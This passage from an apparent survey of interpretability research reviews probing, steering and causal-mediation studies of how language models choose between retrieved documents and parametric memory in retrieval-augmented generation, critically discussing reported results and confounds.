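The classifier may instead be detecting whether the passage answers the question. Lavi, Milo and Geva found a linear direction for this in the middle layers of similar models, and in AttriWiki this property also coincides with the label.

Brink and colleagues tested the probe on other data without retraining it. They used questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, keeping only those the model could not answer without the paragraph. They also used WebQuestions, which has no passages, so the answers must come from memory. In other tests, they paired questions the model could already answer with either random paragraphs or the original ones, and placed the right answer in an unrelated paragraph as a decoy. To test knowledge conflicts, they used short prompts that contradict a fact the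 model had learned.

The three middle columns show the label that a probe would give if it detected only the property named at the top.

| Test | Familiar name | Answer appears in prompt | Passage answers the question | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, unknown answers | document | document | document | document in 92% to over 99% |
| WebQuestions | mostly memory | memory | memory | memory in 95% to over 99% |
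| Known answer, random paragraph | memory | memory | memory | memory in 92% |
| Unrelated paragraph with the answer in it | memory | document | memory | memory in 72% |
| Known answer, original paragraph | memory | document | document | document in 87% |
| Knowledge conflict | mixed | nearly always the right label | always document | macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

The results for SQuAD and WebQuestions are the most impressive but the least informative, because any of the three shortcuts would produce them. Labeling an answer "document" whenever the prompt contains a passage would also produce them, and the random paragraphs rule out only this last explanation.

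Familiarity alone doesn't explain the probe's output when the model knows the answer and also has the original paragraph, because the probe then classifies 87% of answers as coming from the document. Brink and colleagues interpret this figure as a sign that the models favor context over memory. Nobody knows the true source of these answers, so that interpretation assumes the probe is right.

The decoy test is evidence that Layer-LR does more than detect whether the answer appears in the prompt. A probe that did only that would get every case wrong, assuming the correct label is always "memory", as the design implies. Layer-LR got 72% right, though this is well below the 92% for random paragraphs. Either the probe responds partly to the repeated name, or the model sometimes copied the name from the unrelated paragraph. Layer-MLP got only 54% right, so its slightly higher scores on AttriWiki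 probably come from shortcuts such as responding to the repeated name.

In the first five rows, a probe could identify the source of the answer just by detecting whether the passage answers the question. This wouldn't work on the conflict prompts, because they all contain an answer but the model follows it only some of the time. A probe that gave every conflict prompt the same label would have a macro-F1 of about 0.33 if the two sources were equally common (0.67 for one label and 0 for the other). The AttriWiki probe reached 0.771 for Llama, 0.806 for Mistral and 0.793 for Qwen.

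This is the best evidence that the probe detects something close to the source, but familiarity still plays a part. Kim, Kim and colleagues note in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that models facing a conflict rely on memory for facts they are confident of and on the context for less familiar ones. The average also hides poor results in one category, questions about companies and their products, where macro-F1 was 0.37 for Mistral, close to the score for a constant label, and 0.54 for Llama. Brink and colleagues attribute this to AttriWiki having almost no facts about product ownership, but a probe for the source in general should not depend so much on the topic.

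No single shortcut explains all six rows, though a mixture of them might. The simplest explanation is still that the probe detects the answer's source. Its scores of 0.72 to 0.81 on the two tests that best separate source from the shortcuts are a more realistic estimate of its reliability than its 0.96 on AttriWiki.

One could get better labels by changing the name in the passage, running the model again, and counting the document as the source only if the answer changed too. The training data could then include relevant passages that contain familiar names, which are common in real use but missing from AttriWiki.

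### Errors when the source is the wrong one

Brink and colleagues also used the probe to study mistakes. On SQuAD questions that only one source could help answer, they compared the error rate when the probe indicated that source with the rate when it indicated the other.

When the paragraph was irrelevant and the model had to use its memory, answers that the probe attributed to the document had an error rate up to about 70% higher. When the model had to use the paragraph, answers attributed to memory had an error rate about 30% higher. These figures are relative, so a 70% increase could mean 34 errors in 100 answers instead of 20. The difference may arise because a name copied from an irrelevant paragraph is almost certain to be wrong.

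The probe supplied the sources in this test, so its errors affect the result. Running it in a real system would take little extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states, but each model needs its own probe. The researchers spent $2.33 on calls to GPT-4o-mini and used one graphics processor for up to ten hours to add Qwen to the dataset.

### Probes trained on knowledge conflicts

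Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues had earlier trained probes on conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024). Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat its opening words, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". If the model continues with "Italy", it used the context, and if it continues with its earlier answer, "France", it used its memory. The researchers discarded other answers. For each subject, they used the three objects the model considered least likely as false answers, so that it could not have learned them in training.

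Brink and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the middle layers are the most informative about an answer's source. Here too, the classifier could be using the model's familiarity with a fact as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues note that when the document conflicts with memory, models tend to answer from memory if they are confident of the fact.

On these conflict prompts, the AttriWiki probe outperformed the one from Tighidet and colleagues by 13 points for Llama, 6 for Mistral and 4 for Qwen. Brink and colleagues conclude that it is better to train without conflicts. But the two probes differ in more than their training data. The older one uses one layer and the last token of the prompt, while the AttriWiki probe uses all layers and the first generated token, where the state already contains the start of "Italy" or "France". A fair comparison would train both at the same position.

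A related task is to detect the conflict itself, whichever answer the model gives. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. They trained a logistic regression on the state at the final prompt position to tell the two cases apart. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 and then declined slightly.

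Zhao and colleagues trained another probe only on prompts with a conflict, to predict which of the two answers the model would give. The probe improved up to layer 16. Since this is later than layer 14, they suggest that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Token | Best layer (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether passage and memory conflict | Llama3-8B | last of the prompt | 14 |
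| Which answer the model will give | Llama3-8B | last of the prompt | 16 |
| Which answer, with the method of Tighidet and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | last of the prompt | 11 |
| Source of the answer, AttriWiki | Llama-3.1-8B | first generated | 16 (largest weight) |
| Source of the answer, AttriWiki | Llama-3.1-8B | end of the name | 14 (largest weight) |

These results all fall in or near the middle third of the model. They vary too much to show that one step happens two layers before another, since the choice of answer was most decodable at layer 11 with one set of prompts and at layer 16 with another. The layer where a linear probe works best is also not necessarily the layer where the model computes the property.

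The conflict probe has its own confound. Its contradicting passages come from NQSwap, which replaces the answer in a real passage with another name of the same type. The new name may not fit the surrounding sentences, and the probe could detect that mismatch even if the model never knew the right answer. A good check would be to run the probe on questions the model cannot answer from memory. Those prompts don't conflict with the model's knowledge, so a true conflict probe should not respond to them.

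Some interventions suggest that the middle layers affect the choice between the passage and memory. In a companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They selected the features most associated with using the passage or memory, then removed one group and added the other in layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B. Without the edits, the model gave its remembered answer to about 27% of the NQSwap questions. The edits could increase the use of either source. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applies a similar approach to code generation, with an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline.

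*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) looked at the last layer instead. The study replaced the activations of 12 neurons in the small model Phi-1.5 with their averages. This changed 0.4% of the answers from memory to the answer in the context, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were replaced. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The 12 neurons do suppress copying from the context, but they determine very few answers.

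### Marking statements that contradict the model

In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a conflict probe into a complete RAG system, ProbeRAG. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. The language model then processes each statement separately, and a probe on its hidden state predicts whether the statement contradicts what the model knows. The system encloses contradicting statements in special markers before the model answers.

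Gao and colleagues also fine-tune the model to pay more attention to the marked statements. They add to the usual training loss L(CE) a term that falls as attention to these statements rises:

L = (1 − λ) · L(CE) + λ · mean(1 − A(i, j))

Here j runs over the marked tokens and i over the tokens that can attend to them. Performance was best with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Larger values raised attention further but made the answers worse, so more attention to a document does not always mean the model uses it better.

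The probe's training data came from MQuAKE, a dataset for editing facts in models, which has each fact in its original and altered form. Across three models, accuracy was 96.5% to 98.4% on new MQuAKE statements and 79.6% to 88.8% on three question-answering datasets. Gao and colleagues describe the states for agreeing and contradicting statements as linearly separable, but their plots use t-SNE, which distorts distances and can show groups as separate even when no straight boundary divides them in the original space. The probes they compare have two, three or five layers, so their accuracy does not establish linear separability either.

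To find where the conflict appears, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of states at different layers of Qwen models. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

| Layer | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.252 | 0.324 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.315 | 0.545 | 0.318 |
| 8 | 0.221 | 0.324 | 0.232 | 0.458 |
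| 16 | 0.343 | 0.246 | 0.474 | 0.663 |
| 32 | – | 0.432 | 0.655 | 0.480 |
| 64 | – | – | – | 0.698 |

In every model, the divergence is largest at the deepest layer measured. Gao and colleagues call this a clear upward trend, but in the 8B model the divergence drops from 0.545 at layer 4 to 0.232 at layer 8. The late peak also differs from the mid-layer peak that Zhao, Du and colleagues found. The two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured the divergence between distributions for lone statements, while Zhao, Du and colleagues measured a classifier's accuracy on prompts with a passage and a question.

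ProbeRAG's probe processes one statement at a time, so it cannot identify which source the model will use for its answer. It may only detect that a statement is surprising. This limitation matters little for the system's purpose. On FaithEval, a benchmark with misleading contexts, Llama-3.1-8B scored an F1 of 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with a random one and 74.4 with the standard one. The signal is therefore useful to an outside program that acts on it, but this does not imply that the unmodified model uses the signal when it answers.

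### Both answers in the same state

A probe with two labels can assign an answer to only one source. Jun Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, looked separately for the answer from the document and the answer from memory. An ordinary probe can detect only the properties it was trained on, so it could not search a hidden state for "Seattle" in one prompt and "Henry III" in the next. Their entity-aware probe takes the name to look for as an input. Special tokens mark the name, and a small trained addition to the model's weights processes those tokens.

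They found that when document and memory conflict, the conflicting knowledge keeps a "residual presence across layers". When the two agree, their contributions add up, and the size of the sum determines how strongly they affect the output. Brink and colleagues describe the conflicting answers as superposed signals: both coexist in the state, and neither directly suppresses the other. In the Space Needle example, both "New York" and "Seattle" would remain detectable whichever the model writes. The trained addition makes this probe more powerful than a linear one, however, so it may recover names that the model's own later layers could not.

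The researchers also report that separate sets of attention heads move document and memory content between tokens. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) disagree in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, where they found that the most influential heads contribute to both. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) use such heads to track the source of an answer.

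If both answers persist in the hidden state, a single probability describes the source poorly. A value of 0.6 for "memory" could reflect uncertainty in the probe's classification or contributions from both sources. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses two dimensions, so that the contributions of document and memory can vary independently. A strong document signal in such a space does not rule out an answer from memory, because the document's answer can remain in the hidden state even when the model outputs the one from memory.

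## Cases where the right information is in the hidden state but not in the answer

If the document's answer can stay in a hidden state while the model outputs a different one, a probe should be able to recover it on questions that the model gets wrong. Several studies test this with the same basic design. The researchers put a fact in the prompt, so they know the right answer, and train a probe to recover it from the hidden state. They then look only at the prompts that the model answered wrongly and measure

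P(probe is right | model is wrong)

The model's accuracy on these prompts is zero by definition. If the probe does better than guessing, the hidden state contained information about the right answer that the model did not use. Most of these studies test arbitrary facts, such as a random value for a random key, so the wrong answers usually come from another part of the prompt rather than from parametric knowledge.

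### Where the fact is

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, named this pattern "know but don't tell". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on two tasks. In one, the prompt listed 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers and asked for the value of a given key. In the other, the prompt contained 30 documents, only one of which answered the question.

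They placed the relevant pair or document at one of 11 positions between the start and the end of the list. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict that position from the hidden state of the last prompt token. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. With the identifiers, the best layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong value. With the documents, the probe was less accurate, but still more accurate than the model's answers.

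These accuracies cover all prompts, but they set a minimum for the wrong answers. If the probe is right on a share a of all prompts and the model is wrong on a share e, the probe must be right on at least

1 − (1 − a) / e

of the wrong answers. With invented values of a = 0.99 and e = 0.30, that is 97%, but with a = 0.80 it is only 33%. The result for identifiers is therefore much stronger evidence than the one for documents. The comparison also favours the probe, which only has to pick one of 11 positions while the model has to write out the answer.

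With the identifiers, the probe's accuracy rose steadily to 100% at layer 13, but it took more layers when the pair was in the middle of the list. For documents in the middle of the prompt, accuracy peaked late and then declined. Gao, Lu and colleagues compared these peaks with the model's answers on further prompts with 35 to 50 documents. The later the probe peaked for a position, the less often the model answered correctly when the document was there (p < 0.00005). They infer that finding the document early leads to better answers. But each data point is a position, not a single question, and a middle position in a long prompt could cause both the late peak and the poor answers. A better test would compare questions whose documents are in the same position.

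A hidden state can encode the location of a fact without encoding the fact itself. For example, the state at the colon after "Answer" might identify the third document as the relevant one but not encode "New York". An attention head that attends to a document can copy information about the document's position, regardless of what else it copies. The model may then fail to copy the city's name. Gao, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the location is distinct from being able to cite the content.

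*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models can retrieve all the evidence from a long prompt and still fail a problem that they can solve when the prompt is short.

### What the fact is

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, probed for content in Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 32 layers. Their prompts listed up to 100 ten-digit keys, each with a value from 0 to 9, and asked for the key with a given value. The probe had to predict the first digit of the right key, so chance accuracy was 10%. Its accuracy rose in jumps between layers 14 and 20. Attention to the right key and value peaked in nearly the same layers, 15 to 23.

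On harder questions, the probe detected the key only at later layers or not at all. When the question asked for a key whose value lay within a range, the probe's accuracy began to rise only at layer 19, as it did when the model had to find the largest number in a list. When three keys shared the same value, the probe could not detect the second or third in the state just before the first. Even just before the model had to write them, those keys were harder to decode than the first.

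These accuracies suggest that some answers were wrong because the model never retrieved the key. They do not show that the model had the right key and failed to output it, because they include both right and wrong answers. In a separate test with 100 pairs, Phi-3.5-mini got every range question wrong. GPT-4o got 38% right, and 100% when the prompt told it to check each pair in turn, so the task seems to need more steps than a model can perform before it starts its answer.

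### Choosing the wrong candidate

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) probed for whole words, and only on wrong answers. In one task, the prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and, after some filler, "banana" to KEY2. After more filler, the model has to give the value of KEY1. The filler contains the rival word, "banana", 12 times. In the other task, the prompt assigns several values in turn to one key, and the model has to give the first. In both tasks, the right answer is one of about 50 single-token candidate words.

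They divided the errors into two types, using the score z that the output layer gives each token:

gate gap = highest z among the candidates − highest z among all other tokens

value gap = z of the right candidate − highest z among the other candidates

If the gate gap is negative, the model outputs something other than a candidate, such as a punctuation mark. Karim and colleagues describe this as failing to enter answer mode. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model outputs the wrong candidate. They call this a binding error because the model has attached the wrong value to the key. Suppose the correct answer is "apple", and the scores are 5 for "banana", 4 for a full stop and 3 for "apple". The gate gap is 1 and the value gap is −2, so this is a binding error.

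The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. The last three columns show how often a linear probe recovered the right word when the model made a binding error. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

| Question | Filler length (tokens) | Model correct | Binding errors, as a share of all errors | Probe, layer 0 | Probe, layer 18 | Probe, layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
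| Value of KEY1 | 256 | 20.0% | 64% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Value of KEY1 | 512 | 0% | 97% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First value | 256 | 6.9% | 75% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First value | 512 | 0% | 99% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The 74% that Karim and colleagues emphasise comes from the easiest of these four conditions. With more filler, the probes also fail more often, so the information itself seems to fade or become harder to read. The probes may underestimate how much information is in the hidden state, since each had only 400 training prompts for about 50 words. Distance is clearly part of the problem, because when the researchers restated the right value every 128 tokens, the model's score on KEY1 questions with 1,024 tokens of filler rose from 0 to 399 out of 400.

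At the last layer, the signal for "apple" may have raised that word's score but not above the score for "banana", because the output layer computes its scores from the same state that the probe reads. Karim and colleagues therefore go too far, for that layer, in describing the right value as present but not used. Suppose the state contains a signal of strength 1 for "apple", from its assignment to KEY1, and a signal of strength 2 for "banana", from repetition. An output layer that weighs both equally picks "banana". The probe, trained on prompts where the repeated word is never right, can learn to ignore repetition and pick "apple". Checking how often the right value was the model's second choice would help to distinguish values that were not used from values that affected the scores too weakly.

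*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar error, in which a user states a preference and later revises it, but the model returns the old one. When models made this error, a linear probe on the last layer gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. There were 21 possible values, and probes trained on shuffled labels gave the right one 3.2% to 6.4%. Guessing among the values mentioned in the conversation would do better, but would average at most 50%, because at least two values are mentioned.

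Larger models make this type of error too. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final state. Outside researchers cannot probe the hidden states of these closed models to check whether they contained the right answer.

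### Facts redrawn on every trial

A probe may recover a real-world fact because the model learned it in training. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, prevent this by generating new facts for every trial. Each prompt pairs eight nouns from a pool of 47 with eight tasks from a pool of 25, adds 64 random tokens, and then asks for the task of one noun. Because the pairing is random, neither the model nor the probe can infer the task from the noun alone.

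They tested 16 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters, running 600 trials per model with each of three random seeds. They trained the probe on one third of the trials, used another third to choose the layer, and measured accuracy on the rest. Their baseline is 12.5%, the accuracy of guessing at random among the eight tasks in the prompt. This baseline is strict because the probe has to choose among all 25 tasks.

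On wrong answers, the probe's accuracy was 19.6 percentage points above this baseline, averaged over 14 models (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). The other two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, made too few errors to measure. The probe's average accuracy was about 32%, so it still missed the right task in about two thirds of the errors. Its accuracy ranged from 65% for OPT-1.3B to 8% for Pythia-410M, which is below the baseline. More accurate models tended to have a larger share of errors with a recoverable answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues call these errors legible failures.

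They found little such information when a later instruction overwrote a pairing. In these cases, the probe on Pythia-1.4B was only slightly better than the baseline. Guo and colleagues could recover updated values even in the much smaller Pythia-160M, so model size does not explain the disagreement, though differences in the prompts may.

Random pairs are also very different from retrieved documents. Of these studies, only the one by Gao, Lu and colleagues used real documents, and its probe predicted a location. The experiments with random facts show that a model can fail to output an answer that its hidden state contains, but they don't measure how often this happens in RAG.

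### Whether the probe does the work itself

A probe is itself trained, so it might use information in the hidden state to work out an answer that the model never worked out. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists this as a standard criticism of probing and cites Hewitt and Liang's 2019 proposal to also train probes on control tasks. Guo and colleagues use shuffled labels as such a control. Their results show that the probe cannot succeed by memorising its training examples, but not whether the model or the probe picked out the current value.

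Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested the objection on sums such as 327 + 471 in Gemma 2 2B. Their probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. The model was wrong on half of the prompts, so by the formula above, the probes were right on at least 80% of its errors. At layer 5, probes could already read the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum became readable only much later. Probes that did the addition themselves should have succeeded as soon as the digits were readable. The researchers conclude that the model computes at least part of the result. They think the probes probably refine partial and noisy information, so the state may not contain a clean copy of the right answer.

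The low accuracy in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B is a different kind of evidence. At layer 0, the state at the final prompt position depends only on the last token, so no probe could recover "apple" from it.

For tasks that require a lookup, a linear probe gives some protection against the probe doing the lookup itself. With two nouns and two tasks, for example, the state might contain one number for the noun in the question (1 or −1) and another for how the tasks are paired with the nouns (1 or −1). The right task depends on the product of these numbers, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, which gives the right task in at most three of the four cases. The probe could therefore do part of the lookup, but it can be right every time only if the model has already combined the question with the facts.

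This makes the position result for random identifiers hard to explain unless the model does some lookup. The design used by Karim and colleagues gives weaker evidence of lookup because they always ask for the first value assigned, so a probe could learn to find that value without using the question.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the eight pairs fixed and asking about each noun in turn. A probe that detects only which tasks are in the prompt, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The actual average was 37.1 percentage points higher. This control includes prompts that the model answered correctly, but for some models the result must also hold for the errors. Pythia-1.4B answered 25.9% of questions correctly, while its probe was right in 71.4% of the control cases. If the model was about as accurate in the control, the probe must have been right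 on at least 61% of the model's errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was no more accurate than the model, so this calculation gives no minimum.

A second implementation, with four pairs and no random tokens, tested four models. After the noun was changed, the probe's output matched the new noun's task in 73% to 87% of cases and the old noun's task in 10% to 13%. This design best answers the objection that the probe itself does the lookup, compared with the others discussed here, but the linear probe may still help separate a weak signal from a stronger competing one.

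### Disagreement as a sign of error

If the probe is sometimes right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them is a reason to distrust the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues turn this into a score:

c = p if the probe and the model agree, and −p if they disagree

where p is the probe's confidence in its own prediction. If the probe gives "paint" a probability of 0.8 and the model also answers "paint", c is 0.8. If the model answers "sweep", c is −0.8.

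AUROC here measures how well the score separates right from wrong answers. It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The table compares the score with methods that use only the model's output.

| Alternative to the disagreement score | Average advantage of the disagreement score in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's two highest scores | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
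| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, since a probe can be confident both when the model is right and when it is wrong. The last row matters most in practice. The study could not show that the disagreement score is better than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers and needs no probe.

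Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained one probe to predict the model's answer and another to predict the correct sum. Disagreement between the probes identified wrong answers with over 90% accuracy. When they applied probes to the steps of word problems and had the model redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

### Repairing the answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probe to change the model's answers. For each task, they averaged the hidden states of the training prompts for which it was the right answer. When probe and model disagreed, they moved the state at the final prompt position from the average for the model's answer, μ(model), towards the average for the probe's, μ(probe):

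h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ(probe) − μ(model)) / ‖μ(probe) − μ(model)‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the state. The later layers then run as usual. The method never uses the correct answer, and it changes nothing when the probe and the model agree.

This experiment used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table shows five of these models. The columns for a random direction and for the correct task as the target also give the share of wrong answers repaired.

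| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Random direction | Correct task as target | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

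The random-direction control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would help. In DeepSeek-Coder, even the correct target fixed only 18% of errors, so the chosen layer has little effect on that model's answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe's mistakes made over a third of the right answers wrong.

In effect, the method pushes the model to give the probe's answer whenever the two differ. It therefore works best when the probe is more accurate than the model and the later layers respond to the push. Its success shows that the direction can control the answer, but not whether the model uses the weaker signal that the probe originally found, or why that signal did not determine the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues rule out one explanation, that the later layers become less sensitive to this direction when the model answers incorrectly, but leave the cause open.

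Other attempts to steer a model with a probe have failed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models at six steering strengths and reports that moving hidden states along a direction that detects false statements corrected none of the statements. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), steering along a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones barely changed the model's behaviour. These results probably differ from those of the repair experiment because the directions indicate only that something is wrong, while the repair direction points to a specific answer.

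## Blocking and replacing hidden states to test what the answer depends on

Ravulapalli and colleagues changed models' answers by adding a vector to a hidden state, but this does not show which states an answer normally depends on. To identify those states, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the city in the document, and copy one state from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that state contains the difference in a form that the later layers use, which a probe cannot establish.

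### Three runs and two effects

The method, causal mediation analysis, treats a hidden state as a mediator, an intermediate step between a cause (the document) and an outcome (the answer). It requires three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the prompt contains the document under study, and the researchers save the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the key words of the prompt with others, or add random noise to the vectors of those words.
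3. In the restored run, they use the corrupted prompt again but overwrite one hidden state with its saved counterpart from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The overwriting step is activation patching. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, measure the outcome as a log ratio:

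Y = ln[ P(document's answer) / P(remembered answer) ]

The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are then

TE = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)

IE = Y(restored) − Y(corrupted)

TE is the shift in the outcome when the whole document changes. IE is the shift when only one state changes.

Suppose the clean document puts the Space Needle in New York, the corrupted one puts it in Seattle, and the model learned during training that it is in Seattle. The numbers below are invented, and "New" again stands for "New York".

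| State taken from the clean run | P("New") | P("Seattle") | Y | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted run) | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.81 | – | – |
| Full stop after the city, layer 8 | 0.04 | 0.80 | −3.00 | 0.81 | 14% |
| "city" in the question, layer 12 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | 1.86 | 32% |
| Colon after "Answer", layer 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 4.91 | 83% |
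| All (clean run) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 5.89 (total effect) | 100% |

The three shares add up to 129%. Indirect effects can sum to more than 100% because they overlap: content that passes through "city" on its way to the colon is counted at both positions. The shares also depend on the outcome measure. In plain probability, the full stop would account for only 3% of the effect, because P("New") rises by 0.02 out of a possible 0.78.

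The share would always be 100% at the colon after the last layer, because the first answer token depends only on that state. A large effect at the final prompt position in late layers is therefore expected. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each state has a counterpart. "New York" has two tokens here and "Seattle" has one, so a real experiment would use a false city with the same number of tokens as the true one.

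### Attention knockout

Patching changes the content of a state, while attention knockout closes a route between two token positions. An attention head turns its raw scores s into weights:

A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, k), summed over all k ≤ i

Setting s(i, j) to −∞ makes A(i, j) zero, so position i receives no information directly from position j in that layer. The resulting drop in the answer's probability measures how much the answer depended on that direct connection.

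The remaining attention weights still have to sum to 1 after a knockout, so they grow. Suppose the final prompt position gives a weight of 0.5 to the city in the document, 0.3 to "Needle" in the question and 0.2 to everything else. Knocking out the city raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Any change in the answer might then come from losing the city or from doubling the other weights.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* avoids this by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, so the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2. But the weights then sum to 0.5, so the head outputs a kind of vector that later layers would not normally receive.

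### Early evidence from Llama-2 and Phi-2

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied both methods to Llama-2 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). They used 1,209 facts written as unfinished sentences, such as "Eavan Boland was born in". For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a document of five 20-word segments, only one of which contained the answer.

Without a document, a model has to recall the answer from the subject, which here is the poet's name. Wadhwa and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject in the question and, in a separate test, to the answer word in the document.

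| Blocked word | Document in the prompt | Drop in Llama-2 | Drop in Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject in the question | no | 95% | nearly 60% |
| Subject in the question | yes | under 5% | under 5% |
| Answer in the document | yes | 20% | 25% |

So when a document is present, the answer depends far less on information passed from the question's subject to the last token. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut" through the document and hardly use parametric memory.

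In the last row of the table, the models kept most of the answer's probability even with the answer word blocked. The answer may have reached the last token through other words in the prompt, or the models may have recalled it. Because the documents were true, the prompt and the models' memory gave the same answer, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Blocking the question's subject does not rule out recall either, because the documents also name the subject and the models could recall the answer from that mention.

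The prompts also made copying unusually easy. They included an instruction to rely on the context "and not prior knowledge". In the printed example, the document opens with "Eavan Boland was born in Dublin" and the prompt ends with "Eavan Boland was born in", so the model only has to continue a phrase it has just processed.

For causal tracing, they used 50 of the prompts and restored the output of feed-forward blocks. They measured the indirect effect in plain probability:

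IE = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

At the last token of the subject, where earlier work had located factual recall, the average effect in Llama-2 was 0.2 without a document and 0.0375 with one. This fivefold drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model used its memory less, because the two conditions corrupted different amounts of text. The researchers added noise only to the subject when there was no document, but to both the subject and the whole document when there was one. With about a hundred noisy words in the input, the restored output could have had less effect even if the model relied on memory as much as before. A raw difference in probability also depends on how much the noise had lowered the probability. The knockouts are better evidence because they don't have these problems.

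*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a two-page follow-up, reports larger decreases for the same two models, about 10-fold for Llama-2 and 35-fold for Phi-2. It also reports the 20% and 25% drops for blocking the subject without a document, where the earlier paper reports 95% and nearly 60%. The two papers agree on the direction of the change, but their differing figures make the exact sizes unreliable.

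### Relevance and copying in ATLAS

Farahani and Johansson used knowledge conflicts to study ATLAS, a RAG system whose developers trained the language model together with the retriever. The language model's encoder processes the question and the document, and its decoder writes the answer.

They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document. For most experiments they wrote one-sentence documents from 27 templates, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]", and then replaced the true object with another of the same type. These are some of their examples for the question of what the capital of Sweden is:

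| Document | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 0.95 |
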